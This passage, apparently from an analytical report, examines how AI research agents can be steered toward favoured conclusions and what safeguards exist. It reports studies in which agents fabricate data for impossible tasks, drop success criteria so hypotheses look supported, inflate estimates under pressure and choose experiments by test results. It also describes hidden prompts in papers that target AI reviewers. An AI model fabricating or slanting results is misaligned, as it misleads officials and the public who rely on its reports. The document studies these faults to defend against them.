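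Bertran and colleagues also used an AI auditor, which read the full record of each run instead of a summary. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most encouraging instruction and 21% of those with the most sceptical one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the difference in conclusions but didn't close it.

Sometimes asking for a particular answer changes an agent's conclusion with little change in its results. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 ordinary runs. The share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference well within the noise. Codex declared the hypothesis supported in 5 runs, up from 3.

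Claude Code mostly did this by not stating in its plan what would count as support. In 11 of the 20 ordinary runs, the plan gave a rule, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the new request, 12 of the 20 plans gave no rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs reported support. An official who read only the summary would get the wrong answer and miss that most estimates in the table were indistinguishable from zero.

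*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused a direct request for significant results, treating it as scientific misconduct. When the request was to explore the limits of uncertainty, which is how a ministry would probably phrase it, the agents searched through specifications and reported inflated estimates.

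Balani and Panda looked at the last step, explaining results that somebody else has already calculated. They gave a model summaries of four invented studies with one of four instructions, thirty times for each combination. When they asked it to be brutally critical of a study that had found a real effect, 97% of its answers wrongly cast doubt on the effect. None did when the request was neutral. When they asked it to look hard for positive signs in a study too small to settle anything, all thirty answers were wrong, but most unexpectedly treated the study as good evidence of no effect. A second AI model scored the answers, so the exact percentages may be off. Still, a minister who wanted to scrap a scheme that works could make it look doubtful by asking for a very tough review.

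One of the four studies came with a check showing that answer length explained the apparent effect. The model never misdescribed that study in 120 attempts, whatever the instruction. It seems harder to get a model to ignore a problem that is stated plainly in the material it is given.

### Choosing the instrument

A principal can also influence the data before anyone analyses them. Suppose the ministry has 50,000 pages of caseworkers' notes and uses a language model to label each participant as ready for work or not. Somebody has to choose the model and word the instructions, and different choices would give somewhat different labels.

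In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and instruction wording can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of each instruction. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and wording produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses. Where the human labels showed an effect, at least one combination could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%.

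These figures give the chance that a person looking for a misleading combination could find one. Even when the choice was reasonable and made in good faith, about 31% of conclusions were wrong for the best models Baumann and colleagues tested, most often because the analysis missed a real effect. Those models are old by now, and newer ones surely label more accurately. But the study found that accuracy explained much less of the risk than how close a result lay to the significance threshold, so borderline results would still be risky with better labels.

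This kind of selection is easy to overlook because the statistics can be exemplary. The ministry could publish its regression plan before seeing any data, follow it exactly and still get the answer it wanted if it had first tried a few models on the notes.

Rerunning an analysis with the same settings may be enough to produce a preferred answer. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models analyse government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, running every combination of settings ten times. Nobody steered the models towards a result, but identical instructions still produced different estimates, mainly because the models prepared the data differently, for instance in how they treated missing values. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to conclude that there was one.

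That variation is harmless if readers see all the runs, but the ministry could show them only a report it likes. Suppose one honest run in ten favours the scheme. Twenty-two runs would then give the ministry a 90% chance of at least one favourable report, and would cost about $37 at Miao and colleagues' price. The agent that wrote the chosen report would not have searched for a favourable result, and its log would contain no sign of misconduct. The selection could be detected only from the ministry's records of how many times it had run the analysis.

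### When a task cannot be done honestly

Agents also use the cruder method of outright fabrication, often without anyone asking them to. Yang and colleagues built SciIntegrity-Bench, mentioned earlier, from 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly, so the correct response was to stop and explain why. They ran seven models from early 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and read the 231 results by hand. They found problems, including poor methods, in 34.2% of the results, and clear misconduct in 15.6%.

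One task supplied a sensor data file that contained only column headings. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature figures for four machines that didn't exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. All seven models made up data in at least some of the tasks where data were missing, though they often admitted it.

The models avoided the faults that textbooks warn about. None tuned a model on its test data or highlighted only the favourable measures of performance. They did worst when the task called for giving up. Yang and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for finishing tasks, so stopping counts as a failure.

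One experiment tested the effect of pressure on the three tasks with missing data by removing an instruction that had forbidden the agent to stop or report failure. Undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% of runs to 3.2%, but the share of runs completed with synthetic data barely changed, from 57.1% to 55.6%. The pressure therefore had a larger effect on whether agents disclosed synthetic data than on whether they used it. A ministry that never kept records of people who dropped out of its scheme could get a complete-looking analysis of them, and whether the agent disclosed that the data were synthetic might depend on an instruction about meeting the deadline.

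Each type of fault had only three tasks, and Yang and colleagues did the scoring themselves without measuring how well they agreed. The models are also nearly a year old, and the belief effect disappeared between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.5, which shows how quickly such results can go out of date. A somewhat later study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), suggests that the problem still existed in the middle of the year. In it, researchers gave Claude Code and Codex the data, code and text of published papers and nudged them to confirm the findings. Both agents had correctly judged that some analysis couldn't be completed, but after the nudge they dropped that judgement and filled the gaps with numbers taken from the paper. Overall accuracy didn't fall, and Codex's rose from 62% to 74%, so the score alone would have made the nudge look helpful.

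### A literature short of failures

Selected results spread beyond the reports that contain them, because later pipelines read those reports when surveying the field and later models may train on them. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI research systems will amplify the literature's existing bias in this way.

The existing bias toward strong results is well measured. In one study that Chauhan cites, researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and the strong results were 40 points more likely to be published. AI could make this worse by overstating findings. In another study, between 26% and 73% of models' summaries of scientific work, depending on the model, claimed more than the original did.

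Chauhan estimates the amplification by supposing that searching the literature overweights positive findings by a factor of 1.4, writing about them by 1.3 and automated review by 1.2, which multiply to 2.18. The three factors are guesses informed by related studies, and nobody has measured them in a working pipeline. Chauhan also estimates how far the published record overstates success. For psychology the estimate is 56 percentage points, because 92% of published hypotheses look successful but only 36% of a sample of studies replicated. This estimate is rough, since a replication can fail even when the original finding was true.

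Suppose a hundred teams each collect their own data on a scheme that has no effect, and that 60% of positive results and 20% of null results are published. If the teams test honestly, about five will get a false positive, and three of the 22 published papers will report an effect. If they all give their data to an agent that behaves as Luna did, 98 will get a positive result, and more than 99% of the published papers will report an effect. A pipeline that reviewed those papers would find near-unanimous support for an effect that doesn't exist, even if it summarised every paper accurately.

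Publishing more null results, as FARS does, can help, and automated systems could do it more cheaply than people can. But the analysis must first produce null results, and Luna reported only two in 99 trials of a programme that had no effect.

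## Safeguards: fixing methods in advance and keeping open records

The best-known defence against selective search is to make researchers choose their analysis before they see any results. In preregistration, they file a dated plan that states the hypothesis, the main outcome and the statistical test. If the labour ministry had registered "in work six months after the course" as its main outcome, readers would notice that the report praised participants' earnings instead. With one registered test, a useless scheme has only a 5% chance of looking effective.

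### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

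Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If their investigators could have made that measure the main outcome, nearly half of the later trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

But much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the NHLBI became directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, and companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more common. They don't claim that registration caused the decline, and 55 trials are too few to show whether it did.

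Registered reports are a stricter version. Researchers send a journal their plan before they collect data, and if reviewers approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. This also stops journals from choosing papers for their exciting results. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

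Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for claims they already doubt. Registered reports don't seem to be worse research, though. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and about equally creative.

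The evidence for ordinary preregistration, without a journal's promise to publish, is weaker. In *Preregistration in practice* (2023), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no registered plan. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, but they had larger samples. Larger samples detect more real effects, so false positives might have been rarer without changing the overall share of positive results.

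Loose plans are probably part of the problem. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* reviews research showing that plans often lack detail and that researchers often depart from them without saying so. For about half of preregistered psychology experiments, researchers did not report every hypothesis in the plan. In one Dutch clinical trial, researchers made some decisions without considering any alternative, so they could not have registered those decisions in advance. An automated pipeline could do much better, because the ministry could register the actual analysis code and leave almost nothing to decide later.

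A determined principal can still choose a favourable design before registering it, a practice Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". A drug company might work out which patients benefit most and register a trial that enrols only them. The ministry could register a study of the one region where its scheme had done well. The report would be accurate about that region, but most readers would assume it described the whole country.

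### Registering a plan that has already worked

Preregistration works only if the people writing the plan don't know which analysis will give the answer they want. Usually they can't know, because the data don't exist yet, but the ministry's employment records already do. The ministry could easily use its pipeline to try a hundred specifications and then register the one with the most flattering result. The registered test would be certain to succeed, because the ministry would have already seen the result. This is worse than having no plan, because registration would make readers trust the report more.

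*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) discusses the same problem in behavioural experiments with AI agents as participants. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and report only those.

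Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need preregistration because expense no longer limits how many analyses researchers can try. This is a reply to some economists who see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Researchers can still lie about this, but making a false statement on the public record is riskier than leaving the information out.

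Fresh data give better protection than disclosure. If the ministry had to apply its registered plan to next year's participants, a useless scheme would again have only a 5% chance of looking effective, however many analyses the ministry had tried on this year's data. A statistics office could provide the same protection without the wait by withholding a random half of the records until the ministry registered its plan.

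New data don't help if the bias is in the measuring instrument. Suppose the ministry uses a language model to read caseworkers' notes and has adjusted the prompt until the model labels too many participants "ready for work". The same prompt will probably mislabel next year's notes too.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose replacing the instrument instead of the data. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. A prompt that skews one model often fails to skew the next, and nobody can adjust a prompt to suit a model that hasn't come out. The procedure is as follows:

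1. The researcher develops the prompts, settings and statistical analysis on current models.
2. She registers all of them, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The rule must be precise enough for a stranger to apply, and should say what happens if a model gives unusable answers.
3. She waits until a company releases an eligible model.
4. She runs the registered analysis on the first such model and reports that result.

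Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. They took the answer to be none, because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. The second was how often the second day was lower in calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, which is about half the time. They gave both questions to 20 models from four companies, with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. They counted a result as a "hack" if it exceeded the true figure by at least three percentage points, then checked whether the same combination also produced a hack on the next model.

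| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Hacks as a share of all usable results | about 12% | about 24% |

The last row makes the diary result less impressive. If the diary hacks had been pure luck, about three quarters would still have failed on the next model, which is close to what happened. With only 100 pairs, a model guessing at random would reach the 53% threshold 31% of the time, so many of these hacks were probably noise. The peer reviews are more informative. Only about 12% of all their results were hacks, but 26% of the hacks recurred on the next model, so some prompts probably do skew more than one model.

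Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. One of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model also worked on Grok. A researcher who registered the most promising combination would still have failed at least 60% of the time. The procedure detected real effects about as often as repeating the analysis on the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

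Using newer models isn't enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one hack. The experiment covered only two yes-or-no tasks and eleven combinations, and a determined researcher would try many more.

The procedure could protect the ministry's labelling of caseworkers' notes, but not a regression on employment records, because the same code gives the same estimate whichever model runs it. A principal could also privately register many plans and publish the one that worked, though some registries block near-duplicates and others eventually make every plan public. The procedure is weakest against an AI developer studying its own product, because the developer can test prompts on its next model months before anyone else can.

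### What an auditor can see in the logs

Preregistration fixes a pipeline's methods in advance, and an execution log records what it did. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether such logs help an auditor. They gave two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and a version of The AI Scientist, a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes. They invented the puzzle so that neither system could have seen the answers in training.

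The systems had faults that a reader of their papers could easily miss. In one test, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of the test examples, so a legitimate score should have been no higher than about 80%. The AI Scientist twice reported 100%. In several runs it replaced the data with a smaller or invented dataset, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to pursue. The systems should choose by results on training and validation data, and use the test data only for a final check. The researchers took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best test result. The AI Scientist never picked the worst experiment before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A ministry's pipeline that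 chose analyses by their final results would be doing selective search.

Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws, half of them with the flaw, and had a language model look for it. The table shows how often the model was right, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
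| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Choosing a misleading measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. When also given the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the flawed projects and 30% of the sound ones, a ratio of 2.6. Even then, if one project in ten were flawed, more than three quarters of the flags would be false alarms. For now, a flag is a good reason to have someone read the log, but it isn't enough to justify rejecting the paper. The auditor was a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better.

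The persona experiments support the same conclusion, since only the full record showed where the slant began. But both studies used complete logs, which a ministry trying to hide something would not supply.

### Who keeps the log

Luo and colleagues needed more flawed projects than the systems had produced, so they added some flaws by hand and edited the logs to match. A ministry that kept its own logs could edit them to hide flaws.

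A standard cryptographic technique makes such editing detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the text does. The pipeline computes a fingerprint for each log entry from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Changing or deleting an early entry changes every later fingerprint. If the pipeline sends the latest fingerprint to an outside registry every hour, the ministry can't alter the morning's entries in the afternoon without creating a mismatch with the registry's copies.

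This proves only that nobody altered the log after it was made. The ministry could still run its pipeline many times, delete the unwelcome logs and hand over a favourable one. To prevent this, someone outside the ministry has to count the runs. A company that sells access to a model could do it, because every request passes through its servers. But its count would be less trustworthy in a study of its own product, and if the ministry ran an open model on its own computers, no outsider would have a count. It would be safer for the statistics office to let the pipeline reach the employment records only on the office's own machines, where the office could log every query.

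Complete logs would also contain things that nobody should publish. The ministry's would include the names, earnings and perhaps illnesses of people looking for work, and a company's might reveal trade secrets. These are good reasons to keep a log private and also convenient excuses for hiding one. The ministry could publish the fingerprints, the number of runs, the instructions and the code, and let only an auditor bound by confidentiality read the rest. (How much access outside assessors should have is a separate question.)

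Someone also has to be accountable for a false log. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that an AI system can't be an author because it can't bear moral responsibility, so the people who use it must oversee the work, disclose what the system did and answer questions about it. Unlike the pipeline, a named official who certified that the log covered every run would risk their career if it didn't.

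### Recording changes of mind

An execution log can run to thousands of pages without making clear why an agent dropped a hypothesis. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiCompass, a system that records these reasons explicitly. ("Steering" here means guiding an agent well, not biasing it.) EpiCompass keeps a tree of hypotheses and stores, for each one, how strongly the agent believes it and whether each experiment supports it, conflicts with it or has no bearing on it. When the agent revises a hypothesis, the tree also records which conflicts the revision resolves and which observations the revised hypothesis no longer explains. The agent must review the whole tree before it submits an answer.

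The researchers tested EpiCompass on NewtonBench, where agents run simulated experiments to discover altered laws of physics. With EpiCompass, an agent using a small Gemini model recognised conflicting evidence but failed to revise its belief in 9.5% of runs, down from 15.7% without it. Claims that the agent's own data didn't support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%, and the share of laws it found rose from 47% to 61%.

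Nobody has tested whether such a record exposes steering, but it could make some kinds easier to find. If the ministry's agent marked every unwelcome result as irrelevant to whether the scheme works, an auditor could easily see the pattern. In NewtonBench, each hypothesis is a small program, so the auditor could also rerun it against the data and correct the labels. It takes more judgement to decide whether a survey of employers conflicts with the claim that a scheme works. The model also chooses the numbers that represent its beliefs, and an agent told to favour the scheme could fill in a tidy tree that justified favouring it.

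### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a reader may not need to know how the research was done. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released work in which its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, posted its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so no such c exists.

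OpenAI had an obvious interest in announcing a famous result, but readers don't have to take its word. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks that every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. The check gives the same result whoever paid for the proof. It also doesn't matter if an agent tries a million proofs and reports the only one that passes, because the theorem is still true. We would learn almost nothing from one significant result in a million regressions. Fortnow adds that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

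A principal can still choose which theorems to pursue. A company will tend to prefer problems that are famous or help its business, and a proof checker cannot detect which questions were left out.

It can also overstate what a theorem means. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches the claim in the press release. Someone might carelessly formalize the claim as "for every n, there is a fast program for puzzles with n variables." This would be trivially true because there are only finitely many puzzles of each size, so a program could look up the answers in a stored list. The real claim is that one program handles every size. People have to read the definitions to notice the difference, but the definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. Even the correct statement doesn't imply that the algorithm is fast on puzzles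 of practical size.

A valid proof can also rest on a false assumption. As Fortnow explains, many results showing that a problem is hard assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their proofs are still correct, but now that we know the hypothesis is false, they no longer give reason to think the problems are hard.

Most empirical science has no such checker, because a claim such as "this training scheme gets people into work" can't be derived from axioms. Software could verify that the ministry ran exactly the code it had registered and that every planned outcome appears in the report, which would rule out much selective search and reporting. It could not detect whether the records left out people who dropped out, or whether the comparison group was fair.

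## Safeguards: independent funders, models and assessors

Software can check a mathematical proof, but a study of job training needs other people or models to check it. Suppose the labour ministry sends its pipeline's report to ten reviewers and all of them approve it. Their approval is strong evidence that the report is sound only if the reviewers are independent, meaning that when one misses a flaw, the others are no more likely to miss it. Reviewers from ten different companies can still lack this independence if they all learned the same mistake.

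### What ten reviewers are worth

Suppose n reviewers each score a study. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and the average correlation between two reviewers' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The error in the panel's average score then has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent reviewers it would be σ²/n. So n reviewers are worth this many independent ones:

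n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten reviewers with r = 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent reviewers. Hiring more like them would barely help, because the value can never exceed 1/r, about 1.7 here. Two reviewers who think more differently from each other, with r = 0.1, are worth about 1.8, so the ministry would learn more from them than from the ten.

Even this is too generous to some panels. Correlation measures only how reviewers' errors vary together from one study to the next. If every reviewer scores every government scheme three points too high, r can be zero, and averaging their scores doesn't remove the error. A low correlation therefore doesn't rule out bias in a panel whose members all want to please the same client.

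*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and an answer was wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Across three sets of sentences, the models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes, while human annotators, measured the same way, were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

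Judging sentences differs greatly from reviewing a study, but models also make the same errors on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By the formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

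Kohli's models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may not be more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

The obvious remedy is to have one developer's model check another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on fifteen open models. If two reviewers accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept it is

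p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Choosing a more accurate reviewer usually helps more than choosing one from a different model family. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of flawed studies. If their errors were independent, both would miss 9%. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for two models of the same family, both would miss about 17%. With a correlation of 0.26, their average for models of different families, both would still miss about 14%. The benefit of using different families was even smaller in their own data, where the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose slightly with another.

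They also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An auditor could ask two models separately whether the ministry's comparison group was fair, and then whether it was unfair. If both models say yes to both questions, each has made a mistake. But if both consistently say that an unfair group was fair, the check misses the error.

### AI reviewers and the authors who fool them

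AI already does a good deal of peer review. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that the detection company Pangram Labs flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. Some of those flags may be wrong. Some papers at another conference, ICML 2025, contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable.

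*When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that such instructions have produced praise the papers didn't deserve. It also used real conference submissions to test how two AI referees respond to subtler influences, such as an author's prestige, more assertive wording, and a rebuttal the referee might give in to. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) argues that conferences need protection from the models' own biases as well as from deliberate attacks. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) presents AI as a possible answer to the crisis in peer review, but one with problems of its own.

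Correlated errors make manipulation much more rewarding. A phrase that gets a flawed report past one copy of a model will probably work on every copy. The ministry could also test drafts on the model before submitting one, which is hard to do with human referees. If an AI reviewer wrongly passes a flawed report 20% of the time, ten independent drafts would give the ministry an 89% chance of at least one pass, and overlapping drafts somewhat less. It would help if someone outside the ministry chose the reviewing model after the ministry had submitted its final draft.

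### Funding at arm's length

Whoever pays for independent checks can become a new principal. Arm's-length funding is meant to prevent this: a government sets the budget and perhaps the broad aims, and a separate body chooses the projects. In Britain this is called the Haldane principle. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 defines it as the principle that decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. Ministers set the budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), its councils send proposals to outside experts, and panels rank the proposals.

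The principle takes its name from Lord Haldane's 1918 report on the machinery of government. The historian David Edgerton argued in *The "Haldane Principle" and Other Invented Traditions in Science Policy* (2009) that the report contains no such principle and that politicians attached Haldane's name to the idea in the 1960s. The report separated general research from research that a department needs for its own work, and left the second kind to the departments. An evaluation of the labour ministry's own scheme is of the second kind, so even a government that respects the Haldane principle may leave the ministry in charge of the study it most wants to influence. To change that, the ministry would have to give a research council both the evaluation budget and the choice of pipeline.

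Ministers have also overruled the councils. In 2017 and 2018 Australia's education minister, Simon Birmingham, rejected eleven humanities grants, worth A$4.2 million, that the Australian Research Council had recommended. The applicants didn't learn he had intervened until it came out at a Senate hearing. In 2024 Australia gave most of these decisions to a board and limited the minister's power to stop a grant mainly to cases involving national security.

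In Britain a minister got a similar result without vetoing anything. In October 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, publicly accused members of UKRI's equality advisory group of sharing extremist views, and UKRI suspended the group. An investigation cleared the members, and the government paid one of them £15,000 in damages. UKRI kept its legal power over grants throughout, but it depended on Donelan's department for its budget, which must have made her complaint hard to ignore.

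A council's peer review panel can share its profession's blind spots. Holman and Bruner's simulations also showed that a public funder that rewards productivity can end up funding methods that industry has already selected.

### Rivals who agree on a test

Critics usually attack a study after it appears, when its authors have a reputation to defend. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, write down their predictions, and agree beforehand which results would count against each one. A neutral third person often runs the study or settles arguments.

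An early success came in 1988. Gary Latham had found that people worked just as hard towards assigned goals as towards goals they had helped to set, while Miriam Erez had found that taking part made a large difference. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran experiments together and traced most of the disagreement to a few words. Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for an assigned goal, while Erez's had simply announced it. Neither had reported anything false, and a reader would have struggled to find the cause from their papers.

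A more famous case concerned money and happiness. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the newer data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published *Income and Emotional Well-Being: A Conflict Resolved* in 2023. Happiness kept rising with income for most people, but levelled off at around $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth.

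Working with a rival doesn't always settle a dispute. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions and tested them on 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory. When the first results came out in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience. The record of such collaborations is also biased, because people who agree to work with a rival are probably more open to persuasion than those who refuse.

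The labour ministry's natural partner would be a trade union that thinks the scheme is useless. The two could argue over the outcome, the comparison group and the code, then register the specification they agree on before either sees the data. A specification that withstands both sides' objections is much less likely to be one the ministry chose for the answer it gives. With automation this would take little work, since each side could use its own pipeline to search for flaws in the other's proposal.

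### Assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders can't run a rival study to check an AI company's research on its own models without the company's help, because the company owns the models, logs and computers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic compared them to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

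OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. These terms give assessors more freedom than METR (2026) had when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

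A review from October gives the clearest sign of what outside readers can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that people didn't intend). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

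A reader of the public version could therefore have believed only true statements and still overestimated how well the monitoring worked. Selective reporting has this effect whatever the motive. Anthropic may have had a good motive here, since describing how its monitoring fails could help someone evade it.

How much a company lets the public see evidently depends on more than whether it has a veto. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it, but Anthropic removed nothing. The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to take METR's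 word for much of the reasoning.

Even so, the assessors corrected the public account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version of a report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version called it plausible that the speedup exceeded 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in that review too, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

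An assessor can examine only what the company allows. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion about the division by then.

### People who report pressure

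The pressure on OpenAI's economists became known because people disclosed it. An automated pipeline has fewer people who could report such pressure, and the models are unlikely to report it in their place. Under Anthropic's constitution, for instance, Claude should rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, at least for now. Protecting the few people who remain therefore matters more.

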